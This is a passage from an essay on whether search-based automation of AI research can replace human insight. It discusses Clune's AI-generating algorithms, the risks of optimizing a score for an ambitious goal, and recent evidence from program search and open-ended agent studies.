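In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) applies the historical argument to the design of AI. In computer vision, people first wrote whole systems by hand, then designed only the features and let a program learn how to combine them, and after 2012 let networks learn the features too. Clune expects the same to happen to architectures and learning algorithms. He proposes "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn both and also generate the environments in which agents train. His other main argument is that Darwinian evolution, a simple process without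 understanding, produced human intelligence.

Evolution shows that such a process can work, but not that people have enough computing power to run one. Clune acknowledges that evolution needed "unfathomable" amounts of computation. Part of his historical evidence has weakened. He cited architecture searches that held records in image recognition, but later comparisons with random baselines showed how much those searches depended on their human-designed spaces. DiscoRL is better evidence for his programme, because its learned rules improved as the training environments became more varied. Clune was uncertain, and expected hand-designed systems to remain better in the near to middle term.

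Clune also warns against pursuing a very ambitious goal by optimizing a score for it. Nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones with the highest IQ scores, because every bacterium would score zero. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came from research on radar. He proposes letting a search create its own sequence of challenges, so that it can collect useful intermediate steps before anyone knows what they are for.

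### The case for insight

Clune's microwave example also supports the view that search cannot replace insight. Someone working on radar had to recognise that microwaves could cook food, a use that no score measured. Similarly, mathematicians had to recognise the hypercubes in AlphaEvolve's Bruhat result. On this view, computers can supply as many candidates as needed, and the scarce part of research is choosing a good problem and explaining the result.

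Some recent work supports the view that search cannot replace insight. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that program search will probably improve through better search spaces, domain knowledge and evaluation, which people usually supply, rather than through better search procedures. A leading speedrun contestant told METR that ideas were the bottleneck. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends understanding how and why the loss changes with scale, because numerical predictions alone are fragile.

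Much of this evidence comes from systems that did not let the machine choose the problem, so it cannot show that a machine would choose badly. The open-ended study by Kirgis and colleagues left that kind of judgement to agents, which did badly. In Vakil's work on geometry, by contrast, a machine's proof supplied a useful explanation. These are only a few cases, but unlike the size of the gain from a new activation function, they test judgement and explanation directly.
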